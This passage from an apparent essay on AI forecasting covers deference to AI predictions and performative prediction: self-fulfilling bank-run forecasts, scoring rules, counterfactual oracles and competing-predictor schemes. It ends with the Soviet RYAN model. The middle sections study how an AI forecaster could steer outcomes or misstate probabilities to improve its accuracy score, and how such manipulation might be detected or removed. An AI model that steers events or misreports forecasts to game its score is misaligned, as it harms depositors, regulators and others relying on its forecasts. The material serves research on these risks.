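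Naito and Shirado note that 30.6% is twice the 15.3% who gave up the dollar in Study 2's random-generator group, and they infer that the AI kept some influence despite its failures. This is plausible, but the people in Study 2 chose only once, and Study 4 had no random-generator group for comparison.

The rise in accuracy could mislead an observer who saw only the scores into thinking that the AI was getting better at predicting people, when people were adapting to how its predictions affected their rewards. Predictions can also change outcomes in other ways, such as when a company refuses loans to people it expects to default or a public forecast sets off a bank run.

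### Why giving up the dollar can be rational

Philosophers disagree about whether taking only Box B is a mistake. According to causal decision theory, you should choose the act with the best effects. The contents of the box are already fixed, so taking both gets you exactly one dollar more.

Under evidential decision theory, the right act is the one that would be the best news about the outcome. If the AI predicts you well, taking both boxes is evidence that it predicted this and left Box B empty, while taking only Box B is evidence that the box is full.

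Suppose you think that the AI has a probability *p* of predicting your choice correctly. Then the average winnings are:

Only Box B: 3*p*

Both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*

By this calculation, taking only Box B is better if *p* is above two-thirds. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take only Box B win $2.70 on average, and people who take both boxes win $1.30. Defenders of evidential theory see no reason to want to be in the poorer group, while defenders of causal theory reply that everyone in the richer group could have won one more dollar by taking both boxes.

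Naito and Shirado therefore don't call their participants irrational. They suggest that the AI narrowed the futures people considered by leading them to reason evidentially. Someone who is sure that the AI has predicted her choice sees only two possible results, $3 and $1, and overlooks $4 and $0.

The participants' own answers fit this explanation poorly. In Study 2, people on average expected the AI to be right about 62% or 63% of the time. At 62% accuracy, taking only Box B is worth $1.86 on average and taking both is worth $2.14, so evidential theory also recommends taking both. Some individuals surely trusted the AI more than this, but people who gave up the dollar did not clearly trust it more than people who kept it. The accuracy needed to justify taking only Box B is so high because the prize in Box B is small compared with the guaranteed dollar. In the usual version of the paradox,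 Box A holds $1,000 and Box B may hold a million, so anyone who trusts the predictor even slightly more than a coin toss has an evidential reason to leave Box A.

Naito and Shirado also fitted a mathematical model in which people use a mixture of causal and evidential reasoning. They found an 82.6% probability that the AI made evidential reasoning more common, which they acknowledge is below the usual 95% threshold. The evidence that the AI changed people's choices is strong, but the evidence that it did so by making evidential reasoning more common is much weaker.

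Some participants may have been confused. One thought the AI would predict that she wanted the guaranteed dollar, so she took only Box B to do the opposite. But if the AI had predicted that she would take both boxes, Box B would have been empty and she would have won nothing. People with higher AI literacy gave up the dollar more often, so a lack of knowledge about AI doesn't explain the choice.

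### What the boxes can tell us about forecasts of world events

Very little money was at stake, so people may have given up a dollar out of curiosity or for the fun of a gamble. Those who gave it up did tend to like risk more. The same people might think harder about a house or a pension. The interview story involves a more important choice, but the choice was hypothetical.

A larger limit is that these predictions were about the participant's own behaviour. Her choice could be evidence about the prediction because her character influenced both. Most forecasts of world events have no such link to the choices of the people who use them. A farmer's decision to leave her crop uncovered is not evidence that the night will be warmer, nor does an investor's decision to sell her bonds indicate whether two distant countries will fight. In such cases the two theories agree that people should act on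 the forecast and their own aims.

Forecasts about large groups are closer to the situation in the experiment. A voter who reads that turnout among people like her will be low might take her own reluctance as a sign that they will all stay at home. But unlike the participants in the experiment, she has seen the forecast. Any effect on her probably comes from ordinary discouragement, which is easier to understand and perhaps more common.

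The study adds only a little evidence that people defer to AI forecasters. It shows that many people will credit an AI with predictive power even when it has no track record. If people do this because of a label alone, they might defer to an AI forecaster with a real record of success more than its record justifies.

### Should a forecast replace a person's own reasons?

Experiments can measure how much people defer to AI predictions, but not how much they should. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) applies an older debate about human experts to the question of how much people should defer. Preemptionists, such as the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, think a reliable authority's verdict should replace your own reasons. Defenders of the "total evidence" view think you should weigh the verdict together with your own reasons.

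The argument for replacing one's own forecast with an expert's is based on the expert's track record. Suppose an AI forecaster puts the chance of a ceasefire at 70%, a minister thinks it is 40%, and 70% is the best estimate given everything that either of them knows. If she settles on 55%, her expected Brier score is worse by (0.70 − 0.55)² = 0.0225 than if she had adopted the AI's forecast, because her compromise mixes errors into a better estimate. If the AI consistently beats her, she would do best to leave her own opinion out.

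Suppose a general told her privately this morning that he will keep fighting whatever his government signs. The AI has no access to this information. If she replaces all her own reasons with the 70%, she ignores what may be the most important evidence anyone has.

It is hard for the minister to know which situation she is in. She can ask a human analyst whether he has allowed for a report of troop movements near the border. She should lower his estimate only if he hasn't, because otherwise she would be counting the report twice. She can't find this out from a system that returns only "70%". When an adviser can explain the forecast, she can combine her reasons with the adviser's one at a time, and the two views in the philosophical dispute will often lead her to the same number. When the adviser can't explain it, she has to either accept the number as it is or adjust it without knowing what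 it already accounts for, so the dispute matters in practice.

Lange thinks that opacity also strengthens the older objections to preemptionism. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record already accounts for whatever they know. They can't see the hesitation or contradictions that they would see in a struggling human expert. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis has no reasons for her conclusion.

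Some of this applies less to AI forecasters than to the medical systems Lange often uses as examples. A forecaster does express doubt, since 55% is much less confident than 95%, and anyone can score its public forecasts. Many also list their sources, so the minister can check whether the report of troop movements is among them. She still can't see how much that report changed the forecast, and the reasons a language model lists may not be the ones that produced its answer.

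Lange proposes that a person should defer to a proven AI system by default but hold back or reconsider in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This is sensible advice, but it is closer to preemptionism than Lange's description suggests. Under the rule, the user defers unless one of the four exceptions applies, so her own reasons count only in those cases. The exceptions are also hard to apply to the forecasts that matter most. A system may have an excellent record on elections and none on nuclear crises, and someone has to decide which category a disputed election in a nuclear state belongs to. Disagreement between systems is not a reliable sign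 of error if they make the same mistakes, and the correlated errors that Spiro reported suggest they might.

Lange argues that the rule would protect expertise because people have to stay alert for exceptions. But telling people to stay alert doesn't make them do it. In the film experiments, everyone was free to say "I don't know", but hardly anyone with AI did. Spotting an exception also takes knowledge that people may lose after relying on AI for a long time. An institution could make the rule work better by requiring its analysts to write down their own forecasts before they see the AI's. This would keep the analysts in practice and give the institution a record of how often they were right to disagree.

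### Deference that serves a person's aims and deference that removes them

Good forecasts ordinarily add to people's agency, so when participants in an experiment defer heavily to AI predictions, that isn't evidence that they have lost agency. A sailor who accepts every storm warning without question, for example, still decides where to sail and why.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that advice can also change what people want. They object to developers' frequent goal of building AI systems that do what users intend, because people form their intentions partly through using such systems. Each recommendation makes some options more prominent and hides others, so over many rounds the user considers fewer of them. The user still gets what she wants, but the system increasingly shapes what that is. In their simulations, an AI could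 greatly alter simulated people's values even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

Forecasts could change what people want without recommending anything. Suppose a campaign group wants a ban on a pesticide, and an AI forecaster gives it a 4% chance of passing within five years. The group turns to a labelling rule with a 60% chance. If members still want the ban and have only found a better way to reduce the harm, the forecast has served their aims. But suppose the group asks for a forecast on every proposal first and discusses only those with a chance above 50%. After some years its members may no longer think of a ban as something to want, even if nobody lied to them and every forecast was accurate.

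The two cases can look identical to an outsider in the first year, because the group drops the ban in both. But if the forecast rose to 40%, members who had only changed tactics would return to the ban, while members who had lost the aim might not notice the rise. An outsider could also look at whether the group ever pursues something that is unlikely to succeed. Many successful campaigns presumably looked hopeless at the start, and a low probability often rests on the assumption that few people will try.

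Mitelut and colleagues' argument has weaknesses. Their simulated people are very simple, and their paper is chiefly about AI systems with superhuman intelligence. Friends, newspapers and political parties also shape people's aims, so influence alone can't count as a loss of agency. Mitelut and colleagues also suggest that an AI able to predict someone's future choices well enough, for example with 30% accuracy, could be said to preempt that person's agency. But a waiter who correctly guesses a regular customer's order doesn't reduce her agency. Prediction threatens people's agency only if someone uses it to narrow their options, or if they narrow their own options because they think the matter is settled.

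Their remedy is also awkward. They want AI systems to assess how each interaction will affect people's long-term agency, and they think the systems will increasingly have to do this instead of people. Such an assessment is itself a forecast, and people would find it especially hard to check.

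## Forecasts that change what they predict, shown on a bank run

One person acting on a forecast rarely changes the outcome. But if thousands of depositors read that their bank will probably fail and withdraw their money, the bank may fail because of the forecast. A good record then no longer shows that a forecaster only predicted events, because the forecasts may have helped cause them. In some cases, any one of several forecasts would come true if it were published, so whoever chooses the forecast also chooses the outcome.

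### A bank with three correct forecasts

Suppose a trusted AI forecaster publishes a probability *p* that a certain bank will fail this year. If *p* is 30% or less, depositors stay calm, and the bank has a 10% chance of failing because of bad loans it has already made. If *p* is 70% or more, so many people withdraw their money that the chance is 98%, since even a sound bank lends out most of its deposits and can't repay everyone at once. In between, the true chance *R*(*p*) rises in a straight line:

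*R*(*p*) = 0.10 + 2.2(*p* − 0.30)

A forecast is self-consistent if it is correct once people have reacted to it, that is, if *R*(*p*) = *p*. A forecast of 10% is self-consistent because it alarms nobody and leaves the chance of a run at 10%. A forecast of 98% is also self-consistent, because the alarm it causes raises the chance to 98%. On the sloping part of *R*, solving *p* = 0.10 + 2.2(*p* − 0.30) gives a third self-consistent forecast of about 47%.

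The middle one is unstable. If the forecaster starts slightly too high, at 48%, and each week publishes the chance that its last forecast produced, its forecasts rise to 49.6%, 53.1%, 60.9%, 77.9% and 98%. If it starts at 46%, they fall to 45.2%, 43.4%, 39.6%, 31.0%, 12.3% and 10%. Where the slope is 2.2, each update more than doubles the error. Near 10% or 98% the line is flat, so a small error disappears at the next update.

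The expected Brier score of a self-consistent forecast is *p*(1 − *p*):

| Published forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected failures among 1,000 such banks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 100 |
| About 47% | 0.249 | 467 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 980 |

A system that aims only for accuracy gets its best score by publishing a 98% chance of failure, and the bank then almost certainly fails. An auditor who later checked 1,000 such forecasts would find them perfectly calibrated. In a league table, this system would rank well above one that gave each of 1,000 banks a 10% chance of failure and 900 of them survived.

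Neither forecaster lied, so this problem differs from an owner deliberately slanting a forecast. The curve is invented. Deposit insurance gives real depositors less reason to run, and nobody knows the true curve for any bank.

### Can a public forecast be correct at all?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), he thought any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast wrong.

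The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in a 1948 essay, "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". He used the term for a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His best-known example was a solvent bank ruined by a rumour. The 98% forecast fits his description because the bank had only a 10% chance of failing before publication, and publishing the forecast made it accurate.

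In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in a paper about prices, and Herbert Simon did so in one about elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. All three argued that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

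The proof for a single probability uses the gap between the true chance and the forecast, *R*(*p*) − *p*. Because the true chance must lie between 0% and 100%, the gap can't be negative at a forecast of 0% or positive at a forecast of 100%. If *R* is continuous, the gap must therefore be zero at some forecast, and that forecast is correct. For the bank, the gap is 0.10 at a forecast of 0% and −0.02 at 100%, and it crosses zero three times in between.

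Simon was interested in voters who join the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the one who is behind (an underdog effect). Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but loses half a point for every point a published forecast puts her above 50%. If a pollster publishes 52%, the candidate will get 51% and the forecast will be wrong. If the pollster publishes 51.3% instead, she will get about that share.

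So Morgenstern was wrong to think that a reaction always makes a forecast inaccurate. But the theorem guarantees only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the pollster still has to know how voters will react, and if several forecasts would be correct, the theorem doesn't determine which to choose.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Continuity fails when somebody acts only if the forecast reaches a fixed threshold. Suppose a second bank has a 60% chance of failing, or 5% if the government rescues it, and the government rescues any bank whose published chance of failure is 50% or higher. No published forecast can then be correct, because any forecast below 50% leaves the chance at 60% and any forecast of 50% or higher lowers it to 5%.

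The government would want a forecast of 60% because it would be self-defeating. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about AI systems that answer questions. When people ask such a system to identify future risks, they want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them.

An accuracy score gives the system almost no reason to publish a forecast that saves the bank. Publishing 50% instead of 49.9% saves the bank in 55 more cases out of 100, yet both forecasts get a Brier score of about 0.25 whether or not the bank fails. The 60% warning, which lowers the chance of failure to 5%, has a worse expected score of 0.35 (lower is better). A forecaster would therefore rank lower on accuracy for raising the alarm in the most natural way.

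*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) returned to the 1954 question and removed the need for continuity by randomising the forecast. For the second bank, the forecaster could publish 49.9% nine times out of eleven and 50% the other two times. The average chance of failure is then (9 × 60% + 2 × 5%)/11 = 50%, almost exactly the average forecast.

He also showed how to find such forecasts without knowing how people react. The method raises its next forecast if events have happened more often than it forecast in similar past cases, and lowers it if they have happened less often. After many rounds, it draws at random from the forecasting rules it has used so far. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* after *n* cases, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many cases. That is feasible for a school system that predicts which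 pupils will drop out, but much harder for bank runs and wars, where similar cases are few and people may react differently each time.

Calibration of this kind can also be nearly useless. A depositor in the second bank who knows the government's rule can work out that a forecast of 49.9% means a 60% chance of failure, and a forecast of 50% means a 5% chance. The forecasts count as calibrated only under tests that treat almost equal numbers almost alike.

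In Perdomo's own, starker example, an event becomes one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. Randomising between forecasts very close to 50% makes them calibrated, but their Brier score is about 0.25, the worst possible score in this example. A forecast of 0% is off by one point but scores 0.01. Someone planning around the event would clearly prefer the 0% forecast, provided she doesn't mind that the forecaster made the event rare.

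### Learning and steering

In 2020 Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced the problem to machine learning as performative prediction. Machine learning theory usually assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data it will later be used on. The theory of scoring rules made the same assumption, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of it to 1956.

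The new framework replaces the fixed data with data that depend on the model. If people deploy model *θ*, the world produces data *D*(*θ*). Risk(*θ*, *D*) is the average error of model *θ* on data *D*.

A model *θ* is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that *θ* itself produced:

Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) ≤ Risk(*θ′*, *D*(*θ*)) for every model *θ′*

It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data that the other model would produce:

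Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) ≤ Risk(*θ′*, *D*(*θ′*)) for every model *θ′*

For the first bank, 10%, 47% and 98% are all performatively stable, and only 98% is performatively optimal. A forecast is performatively stable if the evidence it produces doesn't contradict it, so 47% qualifies even though the slightest error drives later forecasts away from it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because someone who sees only the evidence that her own stable forecast produced has no reason to change it.

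The 2020 paper also gave a condition under which repeated retraining always settles on one stable model. For a single probability scored with the Brier score, the condition is that the true chance moves by less than one point for every point the forecast moves. The bank's slope of 2.2 violates this, so the weekly updates ended at either 10% or 98%, depending on where they started.

There are now two ways to be accurate. A forecaster can learn what the present world is like, or it can steer the world towards a state that is easier to predict. For a change from an existing forecast *φ* to a new one *θ*, the error splits into two parts:

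Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))]

Suppose the forecaster has been publishing a 10% chance of failure and switches to 98%. The first part of the new score is what the 98% forecast would be expected to get if the bank's risk of failure had not changed, a terrible Brier score of 0.8644. The second part is the effect of steering. The forecast pushes the bank into near-certain failure, which lowers the score by 0.8448. The total is 0.0196, and all of the improvement over the old score of 0.09 comes from steering.

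AI forecasters are ordinarily trained on past events, which they cannot influence, so this training gives them no direct practice in steering outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways in which steering could appear anyway. A system might compare possible answers by the score it expects each to get, taking into account how giving that answer would affect the outcome. A system trained only on past events might also behave oddly once its answers do affect outcomes. Competition could favour steering too. If customers choose the forecaster with the best record, a seller whose alarming forecasts happen to fulfil themselves will gain customers, even though neither the seller nor the system intended this.

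The last of these seems the most likely with current technology because it doesn't require the system to plan. It resembles an experiment in which people adapted to an AI's fixed predictions, which made the predictions look more accurate. All three remain hypotheses about AI systems that forecast world events.

Models that don't use AI have also changed markets. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's research on the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a set price. (The formula is partly named after Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton.) By relying on the formula, traders moved prices towards those it gave. MacKenzie distinguishes between a model that people merely use, one that changes their behaviour, and one that makes the world more like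 the model. The 98% forecast is the third kind, and the warning that triggers a rescue is the second.

The same paper argues against treating this as a technical problem to be solved by finding a stable forecast. It proposes instead that institutions stay involved and keep responding to the effects of the predictions they use. The bank example partly supports this objection. A regulator can use mathematics to find all three stable forecasts but not to decide which to prefer, and would still be worse off not knowing that there were three.

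### How an outsider could detect steering

Suppose a forecaster publishes a 98% chance that a bank will fail, and the bank fails. Nobody can tell from this one case whether the forecaster foresaw the failure or caused it. A longer record may not help. If the forecaster always gives the same number to banks in the same condition, and the number rises smoothly as their condition worsens, the banks with the most alarming forecasts are also the weakest. Researchers then can't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the weakness.

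Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe research by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues on data that would separate a forecast's effect on a bank from the bank's existing weakness. One method is to add a little randomness to the forecasts, so that similar banks sometimes get different ones. Another is to publish forecasts in steps, such as "low", "medium" and "high", and compare banks just above and just below a boundary. These banks are almost equally weak, so if many more of those with the worse label fail, the label probably contributed. Both methods require a record of the published forecasts and the outcomes. Randomising forecasts about real banks would be hard to defend, because the experiment might cause a run.

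### Performative power and market share

Morgenstern already saw that a monopoly forecaster would have a stronger effect than several competing ones. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this idea into a measure. Performative power is how far a firm could change people's behaviour, on average, by changing its predictions or algorithm:

*P* = sup over *f* in *F* of (1/*N*) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*, *f*))]

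Here *F* is the set of changes the firm could make and *N* is the number of people. For each person *u*, *z*(*u*) is what she does now and *z*(*u*, *f*) is what she would do if the firm made change *f*. The function "dist" measures how different those two are, E is the average over chance, and the sum is over everyone. "Sup" means that the firm's power is the largest average difference it could cause in what people do, whether or not it ever does so.

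A traffic app shows why a forecaster's power grows with its market share. Suppose 6,000 drivers plan to cross a bridge that jams if more than 5,000 use it. Half of the drivers who see a forecast of a jam take a tunnel instead. A driver's change is 1 if she switches route and 0 if she doesn't.

An app used by 10% of these drivers reaches 600 of them. If it predicts a jam, 300 switch and 5,700 still cross the bridge, so the forecast is right and the app's performative power is 300/6,000, or 0.05. An app used by 80% of the drivers reaches 4,800. If it predicts a jam, 2,400 switch and only 3,600 cross, so the forecast is wrong and the app's performative power is 0.4. If it predicts a clear bridge instead, all 6,000 come and the bridge jams. The large app therefore can't give a correct yes-or-no forecast to everyone.

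The large app could give different forecasts to different people, though. If it warns only 2,400 of its users, 1,200 of them switch and the other 4,800 drivers cross without a jam. Most people benefit, but the app has misled 2,400 drivers and decided who takes the longer route. The small app can't do this, because even warning all its users diverts only 300. This fits a result in Hardt and colleagues' model, in which a firm has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person.

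The traffic numbers are invented, but researchers have measured something similar in web search. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report an experiment in which a browser extension changed the order of search results. Consistently moving the top result down could change its clicks by as much as 66%. Using this result and assumptions about how much of a website's traffic comes from Google and how often the site appears near the top, they estimate that Google could influence about 30% of the site's visitors. Influence on this scale requires both a large effect on each user and a large market share.

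Market share matters in the bank example too. Suppose a forecaster reaches only a share *s* of the depositors and its effect on the bank shrinks in proportion, so the true chance of failure is:

0.10 + *s*(*R*(*p*) − 0.10)

With a 10% share, even a forecast of 98% raises the chance of failure only to 18.8%. The only self-consistent forecast is then a 10% chance of failure, so a forecast is accurate only if it reflects the true state of the bank's loans. A self-fulfilling failure becomes possible only when the share reaches about 68%. The share must exceed about 91% before the forecaster scores better by causing the failure than by giving the calm forecast.

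Real bank runs probably don't follow this proportion, since a few frightened depositors can alarm the rest. But the example shows why splitting one forecaster's audience among several forecasters can remove a dangerous forecast, even if each of them would like to steer the outcome. Anything else that makes depositors react less, such as deposit insurance, has a similar effect.

This protection depends on the forecasters working independently. Hardt and colleagues show that in a market of equal firms, each firm's power shrinks as the number of firms grows, but firms that collude regain the power of a monopoly. Forecasters could have the same effect without colluding if they use the same model. If five sellers each reach 20% of the depositors and all rent one language model, they may all publish 98% on the same morning.

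Another of their results is too optimistic for the bank example. In their model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes are enough to reduce performative power to zero, because people leave any firm that demands too much of them. A depositor can also leave a forecaster she distrusts, but she still loses her money if other depositors believe its forecast of a run and withdraw theirs first.

### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

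AI safety researchers have studied steering because some of them hoped to make powerful AI safe by building it as an oracle, a system that only answers questions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists performativity among the fundamental problems with this idea.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which tries to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. It works in these steps:

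1. Someone asks a question, and the oracle gives a forecast that nobody has yet seen.
2. With a small probability, a device hides the forecast permanently. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the forecast.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that what happens when people read the answer doesn't affect the reward, which removes the oracle's incentive to make its own forecasts come true.

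The design works for the first bank, which has a 10% chance of failing if nobody reads a forecast. The oracle forecasts 10%, depositors stay calm, and the forecast remains correct. For the second bank, the oracle forecasts 60%, the government steps in, and the chance of failure falls to 5%. That forecast will look wrong, but it gave the government the information it needed about the danger of doing nothing.

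The design gives poor answers when people's reactions to a forecast affect the outcome and the user wants to know what will actually happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. A self-consistent forecast, meaning one that stays correct after it is published, would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

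Hiding forecasts also has drawbacks. If the device hides one forecast in a hundred, developers need 20,000 questions to score 200 answers, and some of the hidden forecasts may be warnings about banks that then fail. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides forecasts only inside the system's own model of the world, which avoids these drawbacks but relies on the model being right.

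Hiding a forecast also works less well in a competitive market. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after a forecast has been hidden, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. A regulator with one oracle in a locked room can follow this rule, but it can't stop depositors from asking another company's system the same question.

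Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits an oracle to a short list of safe answers, which makes it hard for the oracle to manipulate people with a clever message. This limit wouldn't help the first bank, because an oracle limited to answering "10%" or "98%" can still cause the run.

### Changing how forecasts are scored

Perhaps a better scoring rule could remove the reward for steering. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found that the ordinary rules are worse than the first bank example suggests. The forecast that scores best under them usually isn't even self-consistent, although it was in that example.

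For the Brier score, calculus shows why. If the best-scoring forecast *p* lies strictly between 0% and 100%, and *R′*(*p*) is the slope of the true chance at that point, then:

*p* − *R*(*p*) = *R′*(*p*) × (*p* − 0.5)

The left side is the forecaster's misstatement, which is zero only if the forecast is 50% or the slope is zero. The first bank's line is flat at 98%, so the system has no reason to misstate the chance there, but most curves are not flat.

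A third bank has one self-consistent forecast, 30%, and its true chance of a run moves by only one point for every five points the forecast moves. The best-scoring forecast is about 23%, although the chance of a run after that forecast is published is nearly 29%. Understating the danger calms a few depositors and makes the outcome slightly more predictable, which improves the expected score by more than the inaccuracy worsens it.

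Oesterheld and colleagues give their own bank example, with a smooth curve and self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. On their curve, a system optimizing its Brier score should announce that failure is certain, even though the true chance after that announcement is 94.6%. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the average misstatement was equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

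For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that keep the misstatement as small as the designer wants, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. These rules make the reward for accuracy grow exponentially as the forecast rises. That stops a forecaster from gaining much by misstating its forecast, but it makes the stakes very uneven. Suppose each one-point change in the forecast can move the true chance by up to one point, and the designer will tolerate a misstatement of one percentage point. Under such a rule, a small error near 67% lowers the forecaster's score by about 17 million times as much as the same error near 50%. An AI system trained this way might barely learn to forecast anything near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that grow exponentially.

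Such a rule also favours some self-consistent forecasts over others. One version would favour 98% for the first bank, and the opposite version would favour 10%. A designer who wants the bank to survive could choose the second version, but would then be deciding in advance which outcome is better. Someone who had bet against the bank could just as easily choose the first.

When a forecast covers three or more outcomes, such as a bank's survival, takeover or failure, no proper scoring rule can make the misstatement arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model with audits. These rules cover only yes-or-no questions and, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, particular kinds of reaction.

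They see more promise in never letting a system compare the effects of different answers. Developers would treat the outcomes as fixed, train the system to match them, publish its new forecasts and repeat. The system then reaches a self-consistent forecast without choosing it because it scores well. A prediction market also gets close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader is too small to move the price much. For the first bank, though, repeated training that starts from a forecast of 40% leads to 10%, and training that starts from 50% leads to 98%. The system's forecast may therefore still ruin the bank by accident, even though the system no longer has an incentive to ruin it.

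### Forecasting the results of each decision

A regulator could instead ask what would happen under each decision she might make. If the forecast can affect the outcome only through her decision, a forecast that assumes a particular decision doesn't need to account for its own effect on the outcome.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this creates a different incentive to mislead. Hudson repeats their example, which can be applied to a regulator choosing between two rescue plans. Plan A has a 50% chance of saving the bank, and Plan B has a 25% chance. The regulator will adopt the plan with the better forecast, and she can score the forecaster only on that plan, because nobody will see how the other would have turned out.

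An honest forecaster reports 50% for Plan A and 25% for Plan B. She adopts Plan A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. A dishonest forecaster reports 20% for Plan A and 25% for Plan B. She adopts Plan B, for which the forecast is accurate, and the expected score is 0.1875, which is better. The lie about Plan A doesn't hurt the score because she never tests that plan. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if she always picks the plan that looks best.

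The regulator could sometimes pick a plan at random, so that a lie about any plan might be exposed. But she would then have to carry out the plan even if she expected it to fail. Few regulators would promise to do that, and fewer would actually do it. Alternatively, she could let the forecaster choose the plan and reward it according to how good the outcome is. She would then have to specify exactly how good every possible outcome is, and any error in those values would misdirect the forecaster.

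Hudson's solution is to have at least two predictors compete. Each predictor's reward is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so one can gain only what the others lose. The regulator believes the most favourable forecast she gets for each plan, then adopts the plan that looks best.

Suppose both predictors give Plan A a 20% chance of working. If one of them switches to its honest forecast of 50%, the regulator adopts Plan A. The honest predictor then has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and the other has 0.34, so the honest one wins by 0.09. Exaggerating also loses. If one predictor gives Plan B a 90% chance of working, the regulator adopts Plan B, and an honest rival that forecast 25% wins by more than 0.4. A predictor gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, because that helps both predictors equally. Hudson also reports experiments in a simple simulated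 setting, where this training improved both the forecasts and the decisions and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

Competition does not have this effect on ordinary public forecasts. Suppose two forecasters publish the chance that the first bank will fail, depositors react to the average, and the forecasters compete for the better score. If both say 10%, either can win by switching to 98%. The average becomes 54%, past the tipping point of 47%, and the chance of failure rises to 62.8%. That is closer to 98% than to 10%, so the forecaster who switched gets the better score. Any forecast above about 83% would also win. Hudson's method avoids this because the predictors forecast each plan separately and can't change how well a plan works.

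That condition holds if the regulator is the only reader. If depositors learn that the bank will probably fail unless she adopts Plan A, some will withdraw their money before she decides. The forecasts then affect the outcome through these withdrawals, which they did not take as given. Keeping the forecasts confidential would prevent this, but outsiders couldn't check them.

Hudson's main proofs also assume that every predictor knows the true odds. Real predictors are uncertain and may have different information. If they run on similar models, they can share a false belief that Plan A is hopeless. None of them then expects to gain by defending it, so the regulator never tries Plan A and the error isn't discovered.

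## RYAN, the Soviet computer model for predicting nuclear attack

A false forecast of a nuclear attack could start a nuclear war, because a government that expects an attack may strike first. From about 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a secret system to warn of a surprise Western attack. It was called RYAN, an abbreviation of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". People chose the data and sent in reports, and a computer program was supposed to help interpret them, so RYAN wasn't AI in the present sense.

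The evidence that officials deferred to RYAN is mixed. Alarming reports reached Moscow more easily than doubts did. But Soviet leaders still formed their own views of American intentions, and no published document shows that RYAN changed a major decision.

### A score for Soviet strength

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, contains the fullest account of the computer model. A US panel partly declassified it in 2015. The board relied on sources whose identities are still blacked out, and it qualified many of its figures with "reportedly".

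According to the board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. The model used 40,000 weighted data items to compare the overall power of the Soviet Union with that of the United States. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The board never saw the items or their weights, but understood that the items covered whatever the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War.

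The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it:

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

The Politburo, the committee of party leaders that governed the country, reportedly received results once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to a partly blacked-out passage, the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. But the board found no evidence that the military had tied its plans to the model or that the Politburo had based contingency plans on it.

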